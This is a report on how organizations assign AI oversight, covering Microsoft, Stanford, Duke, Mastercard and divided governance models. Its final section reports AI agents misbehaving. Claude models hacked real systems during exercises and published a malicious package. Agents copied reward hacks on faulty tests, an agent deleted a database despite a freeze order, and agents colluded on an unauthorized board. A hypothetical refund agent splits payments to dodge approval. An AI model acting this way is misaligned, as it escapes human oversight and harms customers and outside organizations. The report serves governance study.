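Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency's request to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, check prisoners in, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. An employee reported the request, and a champion passed it to an expert working group. The group rejected the use at traffic stops because the technology was not reliable enough to prevent serious harm from mistakes. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided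 that people kept control of the system and the agency trained its staff. Approving or rejecting the whole request would have been a worse decision.

One refusal doesn't show how often the office rejects a project. Microsoft's totals count the cases teams submitted, but don't separate the projects reviewers stopped from those they changed or approved as they were. The company's results also don't always show that a safeguard worked. For example, its 2025 report describes Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings and requires the radiologist to approve each one. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That could mean the drafts were excellent or that some radiologists had stopped reading them carefully.

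Microsoft 365 Copilot's developers completed privacy and security reviews and consulted responsible AI experts before each release, yet SURF's DPIA still found serious problems. Microsoft's reviewers either missed them or considered them acceptable. A company with a dedicated AI body still needs a separate privacy review, especially one by someone outside the company.

This work takes a lot of people. In May 2024, Microsoft counted 400 employees working on responsible AI, up from 350, and more than half did so full-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The total covers staff across the company, not just its central office. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that they amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Whether 4% is too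 little depends on what those people achieve, but few deployers could afford even a tenth as many people.

### Questions that older reviews left out

Stanford University and Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, created new reviews for AI because existing ones left out important questions. At Stanford, the gap came from the federal rules for institutional review boards, which American universities use to protect people who take part in research. The rules tell these boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. If a computer scientist wants to predict crime from public records, the board can ask whether the project harms anyone whose data it uses, but it isn't supposed to consider what happens if police forces adopt the predictions. A more diligent board couldn't fix this, because the limit is part of its mandate.

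*ESR* (2021), a paper by the designers of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, describes how the review works. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant program at the university submit a statement with their scientific proposal, explaining the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel of academics from across the university comments on the statement and can ask for changes. The researchers can't receive their grant until they complete the process. This timing is sensible because changing a research plan is much easier before anyone has hired staff or collected data.

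The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. *ESR* (2021) reports that the panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the involvement of people the research might affect, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of participants, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. These answers are encouraging, but the researchers were describing their own work, and changing a research plan may not prevent harm later.

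Other researchers have since treated the review as a model. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, for instance, cites it in recommending that funders require ethical reflection from the proposal to the final report. The paper endorses the review's design but does not measure its effects. Evidence on similar reviews is also thin. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences looked at single rounds of review or at ethical practice more broadly, and did not examine whether the reviews changed the research. Refusals seem to be rare. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one.

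At Duke, a model could enter patient care without anyone checking whether it helped. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, warn that hospitals deploy many prediction models without clearly understanding their clinical effects, and often without a plan to monitor them. A research board reviews experiments, and an IT department checks that software runs, but neither would necessarily check whether a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leads to better treatment.

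Since 2021, a group called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight has reviewed these models at Duke. Its committee includes experts in medicine, regulation and statistics, and subgroups deal with regulation, evaluation and implementation. A model passes through four stages, with a checkpoint between one stage and the next:

1. Model development: the developers test the model on past patients' records.
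2. Silent evaluation: the model runs on current patients, but doctors and nurses don't see its predictions.
3. Effectiveness evaluation: clinicians use the model in a limited setting, and the developers measure whether it improves care.
4. General deployment: the hospital uses the model more widely and continues to monitor it.

The silent stage can reveal faults that tests on past records can miss. A sepsis model might correctly identify 90% of cases in those records but raise the alarm an hour after doctors have prescribed antibiotics, which would make it useless on the ward. Duke can discover this without exposing any patient to the model's mistakes.

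Bedoya and colleagues reported that the group was managing 52 models in 2022. Duke has also introduced a faster route with its own evidence requirements, which include staff training materials, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users (Duke Health, *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness*, 2024). The committee may still require approval from a research board before clinical use, so the new review adds to the old one.

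Newer work points to a weakness in the last stage. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper that proposes automated monitoring for medical AI, compares its own system with Duke's. It classifies Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and notes that the framework doesn't specify how to detect drift, a gradual change in patients or data that can make a model less accurate. If drift begins the week after a review, a committee may not find out for months. The paper naturally favors its own approach, and it compares the designs of the two systems, not their results for patients. Still, a committee that makes good decisions before a model's release can be too slow afterwards. Automated monitoring would help, although somebody would still have to decide when to switch a model off.

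The two cases support a dedicated AI body for different reasons. Stanford had to create something new because the older board's rules excluded the question. Duke could perhaps have given an existing quality or safety committee the same experts and four stages, but this would have required so much new work that the committee would effectively have become an AI body.

### Cost, delay, distance and authority

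Critics' first objection is the cost. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told FutureCIO that many organizations mistakenly treat AI governance as a standalone initiative instead of extending what already works, such as data governance. Schwabe, an American law firm, points out that AI oversight and privacy programs both need a data inventory, a process for checking vendors and an impact assessment template, so a company can build these once and use them for both.

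Supporters can accept these points and still want a dedicated body, because sharing a data inventory doesn't require sharing staff. An AI officer can use the privacy office's forms, and a small organization can appoint one person instead of creating a department. But for a company with ten low-risk tools, the critics are right. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich largely agree, since their model starts with existing offices.

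A second worry is delay, because a new body adds another approval to those from privacy, security and legal. A program can hold up every project without reducing much risk, or as IAPP's *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* puts it, "Friction is not governance." If the new body's queue grows too long, managers will be tempted to describe their projects as something other than AI.

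To limit delays, Microsoft sorts cases early so that only the risky ones get a long review. Its managers also claim that clear rules save time. Monika Gupta, who leads a team in the IT division, recalls that engineers initially held back because they weren't sure how to use AI responsibly. Her colleague Naval Tripathi calls the reviews "accelerators". Both are praising their own employer's process, and neither gives a figure for how long a review takes. Their argument is plausible for engineers who were uncertain, but it won't persuade a team that was already ready to launch.

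Distance from product teams is harder to overcome. A central reviewer gets most of their information from what the product team writes on the form, and the team may not recognize that its system is sensitive. IAPP's *AI governance as an enterprise business initiative* notes that even at companies with AI governance offices, such as Uber, Google and Mastercard, the teams that deploy AI carry out the governance process. Microsoft tries to reduce this distance with its champions, who work inside the product groups. That moves part of the work out of the central office, so Microsoft's system has a lot in common with the divided model.

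Independent testing doesn't rely on what the product team chooses to report. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the AI Red Team works independently of product teams and tests the systems the company considers high-risk. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. A dedicated body that can order such tests will learn more than one that only reads assessments, but it costs more.

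A dedicated AI body in a company usually lacks the legal mandate that a data protection officer has. Supporters argue that control over something people need can be just as effective. Stanford's panel can delay a grant, and Duke's committee can keep a model away from patients. At Fontys, the gateway does not connect a user to a model without permission.

This kind of authority may well work better day to day than a data protection officer's right to give advice that managers can ignore. But it is less secure, because the leaders who grant it can take it back. No law requires Microsoft to keep its Office of Responsible AI, and in 2023 the company dissolved a separate Ethics and Society team during wider layoffs.

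## The case for dividing the work between a central AI team and existing offices

Supporters of the divided model think the other two arrangements give one group too many different jobs. A privacy specialist can judge whether the refund agent needs to see a customer's full order history. Testing whether the agent can be tricked into paying a false claim takes someone who knows how attackers work, and checking whether it understands complaints in poor English takes a data scientist. Few people can do all three well. Supporters would therefore leave each job with the office that already does something similar, and keep the central AI team for common rules and hard cases.

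Dividing the work also spreads out the time spent on review. At two days each, 200 AI projects a year would need 400 days of review. If a central team spent five days on each of the 20 hardest projects, and four existing offices split the other 180 at two days each, the central team would need 100 days and each office would need 90. The total would rise to 460 days, but no office would need a full-time reviewer.

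Sentinella and colleagues found that many organizations with mature programs bring in specialists from several departments, whichever office is in charge. IBM's privacy-led program does this, and Singapore has proposed cross-functional committees for financial institutions.

### Keep, learn, redirect, buy

Privacy staff are often given AI oversight as one large assignment. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk cites an IAPP report in which 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance work, and suggests sorting that work into four categories.

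Privacy staff should keep the work they already know how to do, such as the refund agent's impact assessment. Other familiar tasks will require them to learn something new. If a customer asks the retailer to delete their data, the privacy office knows which databases to check and which vendors to contact. But if a vendor has trained a model on that customer's complaints, deleting the records doesn't change the model. The vendor might have to retrain it or use "unlearning" techniques, which many vendors haven't implemented at scale. Privacy staff don't need to design the solution, but they should know enough to ask what deletion means for this system and how the vendor can demonstrate it. Otherwise they may accept a contract the vendor can't fulfill.

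Privacy staff should pass on work that belongs to another office. Security should handle adversarial testing, which means trying to make an agent misbehave (for example by hiding instructions in a complaint). The privacy office can require a bias test, but data scientists should choose the measures and run the test.

The last category is what the organization should buy, such as tools that monitor a model's behavior. Most privacy teams can't build these quickly enough. They can help write the requirements and judge vendors' answers, but someone still has to run the tools after the purchase.

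Redirecting work helps only if someone else can take it on. Troester-Falk warns that many organizations have a few overloaded machine learning engineers and nobody working on AI security. The work then stays with the privacy office because no one else has claimed it and senior managers want an answer. This solves the immediate problem but can weaken the privacy office over time. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the 68% figure is consistent with the warning.

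The scheme is also written from the point of view of a single office. If privacy and security each try to redirect the same task to the other, somebody else has to decide, which is a good reason to have a central AI team, even a very small one.

### One project at Mastercard

Mastercard has a well-documented version of the divided model. Its privacy and data strategy staff worked together on GDPR compliance and joined a single AI governance program in 2022. The following example applies Mastercard's actual steps to a hypothetical project in which one of its product teams wants to buy an agent that answers merchants' questions about disputed payments and can settle small disputes by itself.

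At Mastercard, the product owner completes a scorecard before anyone signs a contract. The owner must describe the origin and quality of the data, the potential for bias, and how much "agency" the AI has, according to The CFO's *How Mastercard's finance engine operationalized AI governance* (2026). An agent that can settle a dispute should get more scrutiny than a chatbot that only explains the rules. John Hearty, who leads AI governance at Mastercard, tells product owners to assume a possible risk is real, since they can show later that they have dealt with it. Mastercard automates the assessment of low-risk projects, according to The Road to Accountable AI's *Caroline Louveaux* (2025), a podcast interview with its chief privacy officer.

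The dispute agent would go to the core team, which focuses on projects that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. Dataversity's *Case Study* describes Hearty's team as five specialists, including a system architect and a model risk expert. They tell the product team which risks to reduce and provide tools, such as bias-testing software they built with the company's developers.

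The core team then calls in other specialists according to the risks it finds. If the agent might reproduce copyrighted text, an intellectual property lawyer joins the review. A cybersecurity expert could examine whether a merchant can manipulate the agent into settling a false claim. The vendor Credo AI reports that Mastercard uses its software for part of the process, to register AI systems and collect evidence from suppliers.

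Anything potentially high-risk goes to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. Asia IP's *LESI 2026* (2026) includes autonomous systems among the uses the council oversees, so the dispute agent would probably go to the council. The council brings in other executives, such as the head of human resources, only when a case requires them. Finally, the product team has to provide evidence that it has reduced the risks.

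One co-chair, Mastercard's chief AI and data officer, is responsible for both commercializing AI and overseeing its governance, according to the company's profile of him, *Greg Ulrich*. The other, the chief privacy officer, provides a counterweight. Sentinella and colleagues don't explain who decides if the two disagree. They describe the core team and the council as advising other departments, so it is unclear whether either can refuse a project.

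The process has coped with rapid growth. The number of AI systems for Hearty's team to assess doubled every year until 2024, when it rose by 60%. However, employees sometimes launched or bought AI without telling the team, which left it with a backlog of older systems to review. The scorecard should catch most new purchases, but it can't catch a free tool that an employee starts using. Hearty also worries that employees will bypass a slow process. Nearly all of this information comes from Mastercard's own staff, who give no figures for rejected projects or for harm the reviews prevented.

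### An owner for every task

The retailer could divide the seven oversight tasks for its refund agent between a central AI team and its existing offices. The head of AI would lead the central team of three, which would include an intake reviewer and a data scientist.

| Task | Owner | Adviser | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of AI | IT asset manager | Head of IT, by refusing to connect an unlisted system |
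| Intake | Intake reviewer | Procurement manager | Head of AI, by rejecting an incomplete request |
| Impact assessment | Privacy manager | Data protection officer | Head of AI, if the remaining risk is too high |
| Testing | Security test lead | Data scientist | Head of security, if the agent fails |
| Release decision | Chief operating officer | Head of AI | Chief operating officer, by refusing approval |
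| Monitoring | Customer service operations manager | Data scientist | Head of AI, by pausing the agent |
| Incident response | Security incident lead | Company lawyer | Security incident lead, by switching the agent off |

Customer service does the daily monitoring because its staff see complaints first. But the department also benefits from the savings, so someone outside it can pause the agent. The data protection officer only advises, as the GDPR intends. Five people can stop the project at some point, but only the chief operating officer can approve or restart it, so everyone knows who decides if the offices disagree.

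These powers have to exist in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should be responsible only for what they have the ability and authority to control, and recommends checking what each accountable person can change. The head of AI can't pause the refund agent if only IT has access to the switch. The retailer should either give the head of AI access or make IT responsible for pausing the agent. Otherwise it will blame the wrong person. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that chief information security officers (CISOs) may be blamed for AI incidents they had no power to prevent.

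### Duplicate reviews and gaps

This arrangement is weakest at the handoff from one office to the next. Offices duplicate each other's reviews because each designed its own form. Privacy, security and procurement all need to know where a vendor stores customers' data, so the vendor may have to answer the question three times. Conflicting conditions are a bigger problem. The security team may want to keep the refund agent's logs for a year to investigate fraud, while the privacy office wants to delete them after 30 days. If each office puts its condition in a separate approval, customer service can follow whichever it prefers.

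A gap can arise even when someone tests how the agent handles poor English. Suppose the data scientist finds that it refuses 9% of valid claims written that way, compared with 3% of other valid claims, and sends the result to the privacy manager. The privacy manager attaches it to the impact assessment and assumes the testers will deal with it, while the data scientist assumes someone senior will decide whether 9% is acceptable. The agent then goes live without anyone having made that decision.

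*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an e-commerce platform where a program manager sets the rules for adversarial testing. A compliance lead handles safety testing before release and tracks findings through a governance platform, tickets and quarterly reports. Another compliance lead rates how serious each failure is. This arrangement may work well, but a finding can pass through several people before anyone acts on it.

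Surveys suggest that unclear responsibility is common. In the 2024 survey by Sentinella and colleagues, 44% of respondents named the lack of a clear mandate as a problem in reporting on AI governance, and 35% named poor integration with related subjects. 24% cited a lack of structured communication as a problem in delivering AI governance, and 15% cited a siloed AI governance team. But 49% cited a poor understanding of AI, so handoffs are probably not the biggest problem for most organizations. Organizations with an AI governance committee were less likely to report an unclear mandate, but the committee may not be the reason, because larger programs are also more likely to have one.

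Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey of more than 500 CISOs. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where someone was, the post varied:

- at companies with revenue below $1 billion, it was most often the CISO (26%);
- between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%);
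- at $10 billion or more, it was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%).

The largest companies are more likely to have an AI executive, but the share with nobody accountable is about the same as at smaller ones. Hiring more specialists doesn't seem to settle who is in charge, though the figures for the largest companies are rough because they come from only 73 CISOs. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a broader survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% of whom pointed to a gap in approval and control. It is easy to agree that controls could be better, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

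*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that documentation standards were inconsistent across teams and that responsibility for keeping the documents was unclear. Engineers struggled to explain the results of fairness tests to compliance staff, and compliance staff struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could use. A finding can therefore reach the right person without leading to any change. Interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) also described compliance teams that had little contact with the departments they were meant to oversee.

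The evidence on duplicate reviews is thinner. Navrina Singh, who runs Credo AI, blames inconsistent impact assessments on dividing the work among several teams, but her company sells software to coordinate that work. Most of the research records complaints and doesn't count duplicated reviews or missed risks. It also doesn't show that the divided model causes more of either than a single office would.

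### Who owns an agent's failures

Agents make handoffs harder because they can act across several departments' systems. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to stop them.

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes a case much like that of the refund agent. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable to its customer. A company still has to decide which of its employees should prevent such a mistake.

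Engineering teams traditionally make whoever builds a component responsible for its faults. Iyer argues that this doesn't work with agents, because a harmful action may involve the model, its instructions, a tool it used and the manager who approved it. Iyer modeled three kinds of team and scored how well each could detect, contain and escalate a range of failures, with up to two points for each ability and six for each failure. The traditional team and the partly AI-based team never scored below three. The team built around agents scored two or less on five of 15 failures, and in four of those five no one clearly owned the problem.

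The worst gaps were between teams. For example, the refund agent might calculate a 73% chance that a claim is valid, and the payment system might treat that as approval. Neither the agent's engineers nor the payment engineers would see anything unusual. Even if the agent's engineers later restored an earlier version of the model, the money would still be gone, and neither team would be responsible for recovering it.

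Iyer cites Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that treated averages of people's income as their exact income and raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts. Iyer acknowledges that the scheme used simple arithmetic, but an AI system's estimates could also be treated as exact. Iyer proposes naming an owner for each boundary between teams, with the authority to fix problems on both sides. An AI agent's sequence of actions and the agreed behavior of its tools also need owners.

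In Iyer's model, adding these three owners removed all five low scores. This is weak evidence for adding them, because Iyer had defined the agent-based team as lacking exactly those owners. The scores come from the model, and only three engineering managers checked whether its categories matched their experience. Iyer acknowledges both limits. The work is a useful list of places to look for gaps, but it doesn't show how often real teams have them.

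Naming an owner is also not enough if that person can't keep up. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a decision for which nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. The paper compares *G*, the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can properly check them. Suppose the refund agent sends 600 large refunds a day to a supervisor who needs five minutes to check each one. In an eight-hour day, the supervisor can check 96, so *G* is more than six times *H*. Approving all 600 on time would leave an average of 48 seconds for each, and the supervisor would have to approve most of them without a proper check.

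Romanchuk and Bondar think that more automated checks can make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the check results instead of the case itself. They recommend making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. That person could, for instance, examine a random sample of 50 refunds a day and have the authority to pause the agent if too many are wrong.

Their argument is conceptual, without field data. They don't establish at what ratio of *G* to *H* a review becomes meaningless, and better tools could raise *H* considerably. The definition is also strict, since a chief operating officer who relies on specialists' reports may not understand the refund agent well enough to satisfy it, yet companies make many sensible decisions this way. The officer still needs a report that explains how the agent could fail, which a page of signatures from four offices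 doesn't provide.

### Making the handoffs work

A single intake form is the simplest way to reduce duplicate reviews. The product team describes the system once, and the central team sends each office the answers it needs. The form has to make sense to both engineers and compliance staff. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers designed an impact assessment template with both groups, and users found that it suited both the AI Act and their normal development work. But if customer service forgets to mention on the form that the agent can pay refunds, every office starts with the same mistake, so the security team should check what the agent can actually do.

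Gaps require written handoffs. Troester-Falk recommends recording these handoffs in the organization's governance documents, because verbal agreements rarely survive staff changes and reorganizations. The written handoff for the 9% error rate could give the head of AI five working days to accept the result or delay the launch. The data scientist would remain responsible until the head of AI confirms receipt. A task with no suitable recipient should also go to the head of AI, so that it doesn't stay with the privacy office by default.

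Dangerous work needs named people responsible for it, as well as named offices. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) examines security incidents involving agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and recommends four roles for every test of a risky agent: a program owner, an owner of the test environment, a security lead with the power to stop the test, and an incident lead. The team that runs the isolated test environment can't be solely responsible for security, because the test may also depend on login, cloud and monitoring systems that other teams run. The paper also recommends that companies be able to trace every consequential action to a person's earlier authorization, though people needn't approve each routine step.

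Mastercard takes a similar view in its *Response to Consultation*, comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Mastercard wants an agent's digital credentials to identify the person or company the agent acts for, and doubts that people could review every purchase an agent makes.

A company can check its handoffs before anything goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests interviewing people about what they think an agent may change, a method it borrows from research on driving. If their answers differ, they don't agree on who is responsible for what. The retailer could ask customer service, IT and security separately who would switch off the refund agent on a Sunday night, and then ask whoever they name to do it.

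## Whether existing reviews detect the risks of agents and deceptive models

Clear handoffs only help if somebody notices the problem. Supporters of existing offices expect those offices' reviews to detect most problems with AI agents once the forms include some new questions. Supporters of a dedicated AI body reply that agents undermine the assumptions behind those reviews, so competent privacy, security and risk reviewers could all complete their forms correctly and still approve a dangerous agent.

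### What each review takes for granted

A privacy officer who writes a DPIA needs to know why the organization is processing personal data and where the data goes. The designers of an ordinary customer database can answer both questions, but the designers of an agent may not be able to. Iyer points out that an agent chooses its tools as it works, and therefore which data it touches. The officer can list every system the agent can reach, but the data flows will vary from one complaint to the next. Anyone who later wants to find out what happened to one customer's data has to reconstruct the agent's decisions, because a list of the systems it contacted doesn't show why it contacted them.

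A security assessor typically looks for someone who wants to do harm and a weakness they could exploit. NIST's guide also covers mistakes and equipment failures, but these too are departures from how the system should work. An agent can do damage while working normally, with valid credentials, on a task its owner gave it. In one of Iyer's examples, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. The agent evidently had the permissions it needed.

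A model validator needs an output that can be right or wrong, such as the probability that a borrower will default. They also need a reason to think the model will keep behaving as it did in the tests. A credit model meets both conditions fairly well, because it produces one number and works the same way until somebody changes it. An agent handling a complaint might search a database, send two emails and make a payment, then handle an identical complaint differently the next day. Its vendor can also change the underlying model without notice. Iyer cites a study that found changes in the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, with no public explanation of the updates. The US bank regulators' guidance on model risk doesn't help here, since it excludes agents.

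### The refund agent on all three forms

Suppose the retailer's refund agent can read complaints, look up orders, write case notes, send emails and pay refunds of up to $50. A supervisor must approve larger refunds. Customer service has told the agent to resolve as many complaints as possible on the day they arrive.

The privacy officer finds that the agent can see each customer's full order history, although it needs only the disputed order, and has IT restrict its access. The officer also notices that customers sometimes mention their health, such as a rash from a skin cream, and sets a short retention period for the case notes. The security team finds that IT copied the agent's permissions from an employee's account, so the agent can change delivery addresses. The team removes that permission and checks that a complaint with hidden instructions can't trigger a payment. An AI specialist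 with no privacy or security experience might have missed these problems.

The retailer has no model validators, so a data scientist tests the agent on 1,000 old complaints, of which 800 deserved a refund. The agent pays 776 of the valid claims and refuses 24. It also pays 10 of the 200 invalid ones. Its error rate is therefore 3.4% (34 errors), which may well be lower than the human staff's. All three reviewers approve the agent.

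A customer then makes a valid claim for a $120 refund. The supervisor's queue is two days long, but the agent is supposed to finish today, so it splits the refund into payments of $50, $50 and $20. This bypasses the only human check on large refunds, and the same method will work for a false claim. The privacy officer's form wouldn't reveal this, because the agent used no new data. The security team would see three valid payments below the limit. The data scientist recorded whether the agent decided to pay, in a test system that had no supervisor's queue to avoid.

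The agent can also do harm without avoiding any limit. Suppose it learns that customers often accept $10 to close a complaint, and starts offering that amount to people who are entitled to $40. It is allowed to send emails and pay $10, and the department's figures improve. A consumer lawyer would object immediately, but only if somebody showed them the emails.

Errors can also build up between two agents. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that looks for fraud, and it confuses two customers at the same address. It writes "possible repeat claimant" in the wrong customer's case notes. The refund agent reads the note, refuses a valid claim and records the refusal. When the fraud agent next checks the file, it treats the refusal as further evidence of fraud. Each agent might have passed its own test, since each responded reasonably to the information it had.

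Some good evidence emerged in 2026 on whether real agents fail in ways that all three forms would miss, which is harder to establish than inventing examples of such failures.

### When Claude entered real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment online. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

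An ordinary security check would probably have found the configuration error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account in July, acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares these incidents with an earlier one at OpenAI, which he had called mainly a failure of containment. He thinks that 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply chain problem because one outside partner had built all four exercises. Existing security and procurement offices know how to deal with both security failures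 and supply chain problems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

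The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. To register, it looked for a phone number, tried to find money to pay for one, and finally used a disposable email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

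Anthropic tested whether the model could tell that these systems were real. It showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the signs, but the task it had already begun seems to have distorted how it read them.

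In another experiment, the researchers edited the record of the incident and reran the model from just before it committed to the plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. Only explicitly stating that the site was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

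Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of this incident, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was read-only. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

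A better form might have helped with Opus 4.7. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and a security reviewer could easily require such a list. The list may be less effective with Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted systems immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. If the refund agent's model behaves similarly, a spending limit in its opening instructions could lose much of its effect during a long session, so the payment system should enforce the limit instead.

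Isolation can't solve the retailer's problem, because the refund agent has to reach the payment system to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Because the access was intentional, a security office would have found no accidental connection.

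The incidents don't simply favor a dedicated AI body either. Anthropic has far more AI expertise than any retailer, but its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. Its auditors knew how to test a model, but they hadn't thought to try a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything, and it found no attempt at concealment. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester was set up to provoke bad behavior.

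In a second set of tests, closer to ordinary office work, Anthropic gave the models software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing a security boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The refund agent that faces a two-day queue for a supervisor similarly can't meet its target without avoiding a control. A reviewer should therefore test it on complaints that it can't properly resolve, which a set of old, completed complaints is unlikely to include.

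### Reviews that assess one agent at a time

All three standard reviews examine one system at a time, which works badly if an agent's behavior depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested for this dependence in 17 experiments with six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, where one agent usually means one session in which a model submitted work.

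Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including code written to cheat.

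Agents running on the same OpenAI model, under the same rule against cheating, cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. A reviewer who tested one agent by itself would have seriously underestimated the problem.

Even without a bad example to follow, 33% of agents in teams whose shared record was still empty cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Most reviewers would consider the sentence harmless. The retailer's instruction to resolve complaints on the day they arrive could have a similar effect, although nobody has tested it.

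Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat was acceptable, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had already been accepted. An internal auditor who corrects a bad decision three months later may therefore find that other agents have already copied it.

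Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The cheating rate was 44% among agents that could see a cheater's work and 2% among the others.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to refunds. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, about 80% of the agents used one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study that ranked models rather differently, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often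 than an OpenAI model. A retailer would have to test the model it uses in a setting similar to the one where it will work.

Agents can also communicate in ways their owners didn't intend. In the OpenAI incident, models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. A reviewer who assessed each agent separately would have had no reason to look for a message board.

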